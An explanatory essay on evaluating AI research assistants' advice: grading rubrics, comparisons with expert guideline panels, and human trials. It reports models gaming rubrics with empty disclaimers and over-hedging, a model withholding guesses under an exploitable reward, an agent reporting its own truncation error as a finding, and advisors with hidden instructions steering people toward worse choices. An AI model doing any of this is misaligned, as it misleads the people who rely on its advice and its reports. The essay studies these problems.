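A penalty can also teach a model to avoid giving advice. Suppose a third memo states only that attendance was 74% with reminders and 70% without. It scores one point for the number and can't trigger the penalty, because it recommends nothing. If the grader wrongly flags the conditional memo with probability *q*, that memo scores 3 − *qw* on average, which is less than the third memo's one point once *w* exceeds 2/*q*. False alarms also raise the minimum penalty needed against the rollout memo, from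 2/*p* to 2/(*p* − *q*).

The penalty therefore has to lie between 2/(*p* − *q*) and 2/*q*. If the grader catches 90% of unsupported advice (*p*) and wrongly flags 10% of sound advice (*q*), any penalty between 2.5 and 20 points works. If it catches 50% and wrongly flags 25%, both limits are 8 points and no penalty works. In this example, the grader has to catch unsupported advice more than twice as often as it flags sound advice for any penalty to work.

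*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a mild version of this problem in a medical model whose reward includes faithfulness to the evidence. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 0 to 0.5 increased accuracy slightly, from 74.6% to 75.1%. Raising it to 1.0 made the model hedge, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point, to 74.1%. A moderate reward for faithfulness doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

The harm can be greater when the reward is flawed. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model trained on an exploitable reward for stating its confidence learned to withhold educated guesses. The published examples are cherry-picked, so they don't establish how often this happens. An assistant that behaved this way would not tell a manager that reminders have about a 31% chance of recovering their cost.

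Models can also learn to hedge by adding cautions that carry no information. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model got the point even though it only noted that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule. In a larger test, Fan and Yoon had a model edit 1,000 answers, removing from each the content that a criterion required and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points it had given before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%.

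Criteria that reward caution can encourage this. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any type. But judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. "Expresses uncertainty" is also a presence criterion, so a model can satisfy it with the same sentence in every report. The clinic's rubric avoids this by requiring the report to state the particular uncertainty that matters.

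Cases where acting is right, such as the one with 10-cent reminders, can discourage empty caution if memos lose points for making no recommendation. In that case, doing nothing would cost the clinic nearly four times as much per appointment as the unsupported rollout would at $2 a reminder.

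## Comparing models' recommendations with experts'

A high rubric score doesn't prove that a model gives good advice, even if the developer has set the penalties well. Researchers therefore also compare models' recommendations with those of experts who had the same evidence.

One way to compare a model's recommendations with experts' is to remove the recommendations from a published paper and have the model write new ones from the rest. This isolates the step from findings to recommendations, and journals provide plenty of papers to use. But the published recommendations may go beyond the paper's evidence, so a model that matches them hasn't necessarily done well.

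Researchers can also give a model the questions and studies that a guideline panel used. Panels that follow GRADE publish both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation, so researchers can see whether the model judged the evidence differently, or judged it the same way and gave different advice. But panels also weigh values and costs that the studies don't report.

With either method, experts can rank or grade the results without knowing who wrote them. The model can then beat the human authors, which is impossible if the authors' answer is correct by definition. But experts may prefer advice for its style or confidence.

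### Hiding a paper's recommendations

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, used ten papers on subjects such as pensions, medical insurance and elderly care in China. They started with the 61 papers that *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024. They dropped those without new empirical findings and those with only brief or general recommendations, then drew the ten from the remaining 28.

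GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received the text preceding each paper's recommendations, with a request for "actionable policy recommendations". Three experts read the same text and ranked the two models' recommendations and the authors' own, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each set came first, second and third overall.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
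| The papers' authors | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Both models are long out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The experts' comments are more useful because they describe faults that developers can look for in any model.

The experts thought DeepSeek's proposals were more innovative than the authors', with more concrete measures, clearer numerical targets and better coordination between government departments. But they also expected the proposals to cost more, carry more risk and meet more resistance. They found GPT-4o's proposals vague, hard to carry out locally and too reliant on weak policy tools. In response to a paper on families who care for disabled elderly people, GPT-4o proposed wider subsidies without saying who would pay for them. It also called for more care workers, although China is already about 3 million short.

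Some of the detail that counted in DeepSeek's favour looks like overreach. One paper reported a survey of which social insurance schemes delivery riders and couriers join. DeepSeek proposed a 5% higher pension for flexible workers who stay insured for ten years, and fines of two to three times the contributions that a delivery platform evades. Ke and colleagues treat such figures as a strength, but a survey of who joins which scheme can't show that 5% is the right bonus. That would require estimating how many more workers would stay insured because of the bonus, and what it would cost. DeepSeek gave a reason for calling the cost to public funds "controllable", but didn't give a figure.

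The authors' proposals for couriers were less specific and ranked lower. So an expert's ranking, like a rubric, can reward recommendations that are actionable but unsupported. The experts noticed the cost problem, but in a ranking a strength can offset a fault. Asking them separately whether each recommendation followed from the paper would have revealed more.

The authors had written paragraphs and the models had written bullet points, so the format would have revealed which text was the authors'. To prevent this, Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the authors' text into bullet points, and people who took no part in the ranking checked that the meaning was unchanged. This removed an obvious clue, but it meant that one of the models being ranked had rewritten text it was ranked against. Condensing also tends to cut the reasons behind a recommendation, which an expert needs to judge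 whether it is warranted.

Experts could still have guessed who wrote each proposal from its length, because DeepSeek's proposals for couriers were several times as long as the authors' condensed ones. Giving all three the same template and word limit from the start would have been fairer.

Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o because its developers trained it on more Chinese material. That may be true, but an experiment with one model from each country can't establish it. DeepSeek also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, which could explain the difference just as well.

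### Rerunning a guideline panel

A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, an opening surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste can leave the body. In 2017 the European Hernia Society published guidelines on preventing and treating these hernias. Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026), in *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, gave GPT-5.1 the society's nine questions and 52 clinical papers chosen to match the evidence of the society's panel. They told it to use only this material and to apply GRADE. Two of the three, both surgeons who work on guidelines, then compared its recommendations with the panel's.

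The two often agreed. For example, both strongly recommended using a synthetic mesh to prevent hernias in patients having a planned permanent stoma of the large bowel, and both advised against repairing a hernia with stitches alone. Śmietański and colleagues report "full or near-full alignment" on six of the nine questions, though their table lists only five as full (one with a reservation) and four as partial.

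"Partial" is a generous label for those four. The study defines it as both recommendations pointing in the same general direction, but in each case the panel had declined to recommend anything.

| Question | Panel | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can patients with few or no symptoms wait instead of having surgery? | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to wait |
| Is keyhole surgery as good as open surgery? | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to consider keyhole surgery for suitable patients |
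| Which open technique is best? | No preferred position for the mesh | Suggests placing a synthetic mesh behind the muscle where feasible, and strongly advises against one use of collagen mesh |
| Which mesh material is best? | No specific recommendation | Recommends synthetic mesh and discourages routine use of biological mesh |

This pattern may mean that the model gave advice the weak evidence couldn't support, or that the panel was too cautious and didn't give surgeons guidance that it could have.

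The strongest evidence that GPT-5.1 overreached is its advice on the collagen mesh. The model made a strong recommendation against laying the mesh over the muscle, mainly because one long-term series of patients had a very high recurrence rate. GRADE discourages strong recommendations on such limited evidence, and Śmietański and colleagues concede that this one is "arguably too assertive". Maida and colleagues found similarly inflated certainty in GPT-5's answers about colorectal guidelines.

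The advice on keyhole surgery is doubtful too. Patients who had it left hospital sooner and had fewer wound problems, but surgeons may choose it for patients with easier cases, who would have recovered faster anyway. GPT-5.1 limited its advice to suitable patients and experienced centres and labelled the certainty low, which makes the recommendation more modest but doesn't resolve this problem.

The strongest argument that the panel was too cautious concerns waiting instead of operating. A surgeon whose patient has no symptoms must choose one or the other, even without a recommendation from the panel. Surgery has risks and the hernia often returns afterward, while many hernias never cause trouble. Waiting also leaves surgery available later. A conditional recommendation to wait therefore seems sensible even if the evidence is poor, and GRADE allows conditional recommendations on low-certainty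 evidence.

So neither explanation fits all four questions. A researcher could find out more by asking the panel's members privately what they would do for a typical patient, but nobody has done this. If nearly all of them would wait, GPT-5.1 only wrote down what the panel already believed. If they were evenly split, a recommendation either way would be harder to defend.

GPT-5.1 was given the panel's guideline, which makes its agreement with the panel less impressive. Śmietański and colleagues instructed it not to simply copy the conclusions, but it could still have used them as a guide. The disagreements are more informative, because the model departed from conclusions it had been given. They are still hard to interpret, because the instruction not to copy might have led the model to add recommendations it would not otherwise have made. The researchers also ran the task only once, so some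 of the disagreements might disappear on a second run.

### Testing the experts' contribution

*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of a guideline panel's work. Two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, separately search for studies, select them, extract the data and rate the certainty of the evidence. If the models disagree, the system usually refers the matter to a human expert. A group of AI agents then drafts the recommendation, with each agent playing a role such as health economist or patient representative.

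Lin and colleagues compared the system's drafts with guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The drafts agreed with NICE's recommendations on 11 of 12 eye care questions (92%), though one of the 11 was only a partial match. On 20 questions from four other specialties, they agreed 90% of the time.

In these tests, every step began with NICE's own material from the previous step, so the drafting agents worked from evidence that NICE had already selected and rated. The tests therefore isolate the task of drawing recommendations from findings, but they don't show how errors would build up in a full review.

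Lin and colleagues then removed the experts, the second model and the agents that cross-check the work, so GPT-4.1 did each step alone. The table shows how often the results agreed with NICE.

| | Full system | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias in the studies | 82.80% | 69.54% |
| Certainty of evidence | 86.06% | 68.78% |
| Recommendations that match exactly | 83.33% | 50.00% |

In a trial, the people who enrol patients shouldn't be able to foresee which treatment the next patient will get. Trials sometimes use sealed envelopes to ensure this. GPT-4.1 often marked a study as low risk on this point because the word "sealed" appeared, while experts noticed that the paper lacked the details needed to judge the risk. A research assistant that misses such gaps will rate the evidence too highly, and may then give overly firm advice.

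Lin and colleagues present these drops as evidence that human experts are needed. That is plausible for the ratings of bias and certainty, although the test removed the experts and the second model together, so it can't separate their contributions. It is doubtful for the recommendations, because no expert took part in the agents' deliberations in this test. That drop probably comes from replacing a group of agents with a single one. It is also only four questions out of 12, which could be chance.

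NICE publishes its guidelines online, so the models may have learned some of them in training. To check for this, Lin and colleagues used six questions from guidelines published between April 2025 and March 2026, after both models were released. This time the system went from question to recommendation without NICE's intermediate material, though specialists still helped. All six recommendations were in the same direction as NICE's.

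This makes it less likely that memory explains the earlier results, but it is an easier test than an exact match. Two recommendations can point the same way but differ in strength, and models often make theirs too strong. With only six questions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 54% even after a perfect score.

### A live update

Lin and colleagues also tried GUIDE on a guideline that needed updating. In 2017, NICE had told doctors not to offer artificial lenses that let people see both near and far after cataract surgery. Two specialists used GUIDE to review the newer evidence, while a separate committee did so without it. The specialists took 192 minutes and the committee took 23 days. Both groups concluded that doctors should now "consider" such lenses.

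Fifteen outside specialists then rated the original recommendation and the two new ones from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), without knowing where each came from.

| Recommendation | Average rating | Specialists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's original | 1.53 | 2 of 15 |
| GUIDE team's update | 3.73 | 10 of 15 |
| Human-only update | 3.87 | 11 of 15 |

The difference between the two updates was not statistically significant, and Lin and colleagues call the outcomes comparable. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a real difference. The updates also gave much the same advice, so the specialists were mostly comparing how it was worded. The experiment does show that specialists with GUIDE can reach the same conclusion as a full committee in far less time, at least on this question.

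The study doesn't show what GUIDE would have recommended without the specialists. GUIDE's initial plan left out costs, and the specialists had to add them. Its first search returned 9,740 records, which the specialists narrowed to 1,111 by restricting study types. Ke and colleagues' experts also criticised models for neglecting costs, so it makes sense to check any model that gives advice for this omission.

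Four of the 15 specialists did not agree with the human committee's recommendation. If 11 of the 15 agreed with a model's recommendation, the model would have done as well as the committee, but a researcher who expected all 15 to agree would call that a failure.

### When blind graders can tell who wrote what

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short summary of the research on one clinical question. In early 2025, three models (Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) summarised the research on the same ten questions, using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then graded the four summaries for each of five questions other than their own, without knowing which specialist or model had written them.

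Because these were summaries, the study doesn't directly measure advice. It is more useful for what it reveals about blind grading.

The specialists identified the human summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four. Some clues were superficial. Typing errors suggested a person, and the label "systematic review" in a summary suggested a model. Other clues concerned the content. Seven of the specialists who identified the human summary mentioned expert opinion or judgment, compared with one of those who guessed wrong.

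The readers also preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 cases. Some of this preference could come from recognising a colleague's work, since a reader who thinks an expert wrote something may trust it more. Researchers can check whether readers who guessed wrong about which summary was human still tend to prefer the human one. If they do, its quality is a more likely reason.

Experts scored only slightly higher than the best model, Sonnet. For correctness, experts averaged 9.14 out of 10 and Sonnet averaged 9.12. For usefulness, experts averaged 8.14 and Sonnet averaged 7.34, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Graders started at 10 on correctness and deducted a point for each flaw, so a summary with few errors scored well even if it offered little insight.

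The written comments covered some of what the scores missed. One reviewer thought that "just listing stuff rather than making recommendations" was typical of a model. Others praised a summary that went beyond the data to help a clinician interpret them. They also valued a warning that it was "too premature to draw any definitive conclusion" about a controversial topic. These specialists seem to have wanted advice only when the evidence supports it, which is also what a good rubric should reward.

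They also liked some expert opinions that had no reference. An automatic checker might treat such an opinion as unsupported, and a model trained to imitate it might learn to sound experienced when it has no experience. If a specialist bases advice on what they have seen in practice, it is better to say so, so that the reader can decide how much weight to give it.

### Measuring models against an employer's standard

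An employer can compare a model with experts by asking whether it would accept the model's work from a member of staff, without needing an expert-written text for every task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, did this with tasks from its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

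In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models had done 65% of the job. They may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

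GPT-6 Astra drew a bad implication from a correct observation while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, when it should have raised the limit and run the experiment again. Someone who relied on the report might have rejected a good model.

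Newer models have not solved the problem. Epoch tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. So developers can't rely on such an index to choose a model for giving advice.

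In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The last problem matters most here because an assistant that can't tell which finding should change a decision may give clear, well-supported advice about a minor result and leave out the important one. A grader that checked each recommendation separately would miss the omission, because every recommendation could be sound.

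The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Developers often have a model write several drafts and choose the best, but this result suggests the model would choose poorly if an expert had written one of the drafts. For the same reason, a model shouldn't judge comparisons between its own recommendations and those of experts.

Epoch's standard won't suit every employer. For example, it expects its charts to follow a particular style, which a hospital or a bank wouldn't care about. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-drawing task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete in one attempt, so the scores leave out some of what the models do well.

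Results also vary with the kind of judgment a task requires. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits Epoch's results, since choosing a question and picking out a key finding both require judging what is worth knowing.

### Designing a fairer comparison

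Most of these studies measure how closely a model agrees with experts, or how much experts like its advice. Neither measure shows whether the advice is right. Suppose a panel correctly answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that copies the panel agrees with it on every question and is also right 80% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the panel's, agrees with the panel on only 77% of questions. Training models to maximise agreement would therefore favour the less accurate model.

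Cases with a known answer, such as the clinic's reminders, avoid this problem. Experts and models could both advise the manager, and a researcher could count how many of each recommend the rollout. The researcher could also see whether the experts overreach, which is impossible when their advice is used as the answer key.

The questions that real guidelines address rarely have a known correct answer, but later evidence can sometimes supply one. A researcher could record a model's and an expert panel's recommendations today, then see which are better supported as new trials appear. Testing the model on an old guideline's questions would be faster, but a current model may already have learned the later trials' results in training.

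A second group of experts would show how much agreement to expect, as it would when checking a grader. None of the studies of guideline panels used a second panel this way across a whole set of questions. The cataract update came closest, but it covered only one question.

A researcher can test whether a model's advice comes from the studies or from memory by changing the evidence. GPT-5.1 strongly recommended preventive mesh, which several trials support. A researcher could remove those trials from the 52 papers and run the task again. If the model still made a strong recommendation, it would be relying on something other than the evidence it was given, such as the published guideline. The same test works for any report that a developer can rerun, and an expert needs to know only that the advice should have become weaker, not what the right answer is.

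## Testing what the advice does to the people who decide

Advice can match an expert panel's and still lead to a bad decision, because the reader may misunderstand it or follow it where it doesn't apply. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and see what they choose. People sometimes think highly of advice that makes their decisions worse, so researchers can't rely on the easier method of asking them whether it was good.

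### High ratings for bad advice

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an early experiment on this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using interviews and a spreadsheet. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose correctly, compared with 60 to 70% of those who had it. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations higher in quality, whether or not the choice was right. A current model might well solve this case, but quality ratings would be no better at revealing a newer model's mistakes.

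The people who receive the advice can also misjudge it. In September 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisors had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants faced ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, including one the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an advisor.

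The misaligned advisors multiplied participants' odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight, but 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called one of these advisors helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral advisor.

A model that learns to give firm advice because graders like it hasn't been told to harm anyone, so it would probably affect decisions less than the misaligned advisors did. But a developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have approved those advisors.

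### An agent that took sides at random

Companies often count on experts to catch bad advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested whether experts make those decisions.

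The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend its voluntary advisory service to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth keeping.

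The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists this as one of four analytical decisions on which both options were defensible.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much farms changed after some of them joined | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences |
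| Which farms to assess | Those that had enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). That can be enough to reverse the recommendation when the threshold is 3 to 4%.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the recommendation itself. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option.

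Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

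The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Its lean shifted the recommendation by 17 points (p = 0.069). It also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate (p = 0.110). Neither result is statistically significant. The p-values imply 95% intervals of very roughly −1 to 35 points for the first effect and −5 to 51 for the second, so the trial can't distinguish a large effect from none.

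The agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four randomly assigned leans to predict whether each analyst would recommend a rollout or discontinuation. Their predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The result needs to be replicated, but it is plausible given how much each decision could change the estimate.

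It also reveals a gap in the rubrics described earlier. A grader could give a recommendation full marks because it followed from the analyst's estimate. But a firm recommendation would still overreach if a different defensible choice on one question would have reversed it. A warranted implication might be "The service passes your threshold if you care about yield per hectare, but not if you care about yield per dollar."

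### Did the analysts know?

After the task, most analysts accurately recalled what they had decided, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

That doesn't prove they were unaware of its influence. Someone who finds an argument convincing may see no reason to credit the software that supplied it. But a board that read these explanations would think it was getting an independent judgment. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as the rest, so the analysts' confidence wouldn't help the board either.

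The Transmitter describes an experiment, run long before AI agents existed, in which researchers changed the listing prices that estate agents saw. The prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

One explanation is that the agent usually spoke first. On 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

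The study has several limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, there was only one task, which used invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration guards against choosing an analysis to suit the results, and that protection is weaker when some results may already exist. It would be hard to produce a 72-point effect by choosing the analysis, but the late registration is another reason for caution about the smaller effects.

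In a separate check, an agent with no instructions to take a side still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, their analyses could therefore agree because the model tends to favor certain options, and a reader could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

### Fewer mistakes, and what to do about the influence

The agent did reduce serious flaws in method or code, which appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it, compared with 55% of those by another 11 analysts who worked without AI. Those analysts also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. These figures come from IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report.

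The difference in flaws, about 6 of 11 against 3 of 50, is too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance. But 新智元 says that the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits. Even so, it would be strange to respond to this study by telling analysts to stop using agents, because they would probably make more mistakes and would still settle questions that have no right answer by habit.

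Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also propose making decision points visible during the work, and having organisations decide which judgments a person needs to make and allow time for them. The trial didn't test these remedies. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, because analysts often gave up a position when the agent disagreed.

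Turner wants to be able to explain how an analysis's conclusions would change under the alternatives. For a research assistant, this is probably the most practical remedy. Four decisions with two options each give only 16 versions of the analysis. An agent could run them all and report how many pass the board's threshold and which decision makes the most difference. Some versions would make more sense than others, but the board would at least know whether its choice depended on which one the agent used.

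### Errors that people don't catch

People can also miss mistakes in an agent's work when the task has a right answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent while thinking aloud. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and the result was supposed to inform a decision on whether to invest in the feature.

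The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Working alone, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used as predictors. The model's accuracy was 90% or more, but that doesn't show whether it could predict a real departure.

Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, though four of them rated their own data science expertise as high. Two participants had the agent check its work or had agents criticise each other. Both finished every part of the task but missed the flaw.

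Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. With more time, some participants might have both understood their work and finished it. Ma and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people doing one task.

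Participants also reviewed a finished analysis without using AI. Most errors stated openly in the text were easy to find. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a certain tool. But nobody noticed the mistake when the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. This error is in the step from a finding to its implication, so readers have to compare the two to catch it.

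A model that helped grade the main task sometimes missed the flaw in the predictions too, and the human graders had to correct the model. Developers therefore can't assume that the grader and the reader will make up for each other's mistakes.

### A trial for advice

None of these experiments shows whether an ordinary research assistant's advice improves decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues used decisions without a right answer, so they could measure the agent's influence but not whether it helped. The advisors in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were designed to mislead people. A developer would want to test the advice that users will get, on decisions with a known best choice.

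The clinic's reminders would work well. A researcher could recruit clinic managers and randomly assign each to one of three groups, or arms.

| Arm | What the manager receives |
|---|---|
| No AI | The trial's paper and the clinic's costs |
| Findings only | The costs and the assistant's summary of the results, with the 4-point rise and its interval |
| Findings plus recommendation | The same summary and the assistant's advice |

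Comparing the first two arms shows whether the assistant's summary is useful, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the recommendation. Without the findings-only arm, the benefit of a good summary could mask the harm done by bad advice.

The researcher should include both sound and unsound recommendations and record how managers respond to each. Suppose managers choose correctly 60% of the time with only the findings, 90% with a sound recommendation added, and 30% with an unsound one added. If a share *a* of the assistant's recommendations is sound, managers who receive them choose correctly in 0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) of cases, which exceeds 60% only if *a* is more than half.

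If skilled managers get 80% right from the findings alone, the advice has to be sound more than 83% of the time to help them. The same assistant could therefore help beginners and harm experts. The Transmitter describes a similar pattern among 50 professionals who read mammograms. The six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool. A trial should report results by skill level, since an average could hide these differences.

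The share of correct choices isn't enough either, because some mistakes cost more than others. Sending reminders loses the clinic 40 cents per appointment if each reminder costs $2, but gains it $1.50 if each costs 10 cents. Suppose one report persuades 90% of managers to send reminders in both cases, while a more careful report persuades 20% in the first case and 60% in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the careful report leads to more correct choices (70% against 50%) but a smaller average gain per appointment (41 cents against about 50).

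| Report | Correct choices | Average gain per appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes everyone to act | 50% | $0.50 |
| More careful | 70% | $0.41 |

The pushy report earns more because the case that favours acting has higher stakes. A researcher who used only these two cases might conclude that reports should overreach. The cases should have similar stakes on both sides, and the researcher should publish the results for each case as well as the average.

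The researcher should also check whether managers understood the advice. One way is to tell them, after they choose, that the supplier now charges $1.50, which makes a rollout worthwhile, and ask whether they want to change their decision. A manager who remembers only "don't send reminders" will probably keep the original decision, while one who remembers the $1.60 threshold should switch.

Simulated readers can help find problems in the materials and can also supply a training signal, but they can't replace the managers. Blind expert ratings of the same report would also be useful, because they would show how often experts give high marks to advice that leads people to choose badly.

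### What goes wrong in practice

Researchers call a trial of how AI affects people's performance a "human uplift study", even when performance falls. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviewees' studies had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split evenly between two arms, can reliably detect a rise in correct choices from 60% to about 84%, but not a smaller one. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 people per arm if each makes one decision. Giving each person several cases reduces this number, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

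The no-AI arm causes the most trouble because participants can easily open a chatbot on their phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. The practitioners suggest restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end that lets participants admit to cheating without losing pay or being penalized in other ways.

Some people also refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger study that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable because so many programmers declined to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than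 it is.

An alternative is to let both groups use whatever tools they like. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) describes a test in which all participants could use other AI tools and search the web, but only half could see the agent's suggestions. This design measures what the agent adds to people's normal way of working. It would also suit the clinic managers, but the result would depend on which other tools they had at the time.

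The time people take can be misleading too. People without the agent may give up early on a hard task, while those with it may work longer because they expect a better result. A shorter time is an improvement only if the decisions are at least as good.

Participants usually know whether they are using AI, and their expectations can affect how they perform. Comparing findings alone with findings plus a recommendation largely avoids this problem, because both groups receive text from the same assistant and neither needs to know what the other received. It also makes cheating less of a problem, although a manager given only the findings could still paste them into a chatbot and ask what to do.

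Paskov and colleagues report several other difficulties. Experts' time is expensive, so one researcher studied law students instead of lawyers. People vary in how well they use AI, so researchers can give everyone some training or balance the groups for experience. Companies sometimes update a model during a study, so early and late participants test different versions. For written advice, researchers can avoid this by generating all the reports before the trial.

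Even a well-run trial may be out of date by the time it is published, because models improve and people get used to them. One interviewee suggests using the gradual releases that companies already plan. If a company adds recommendations to its research assistant in some offices before others, in random order, it can compare the offices' decisions without recruiting anyone for an artificial task. But real decisions seldom have a known best choice, so the company would need to track results such as missed appointments and costs for long enough to see which offices did better.
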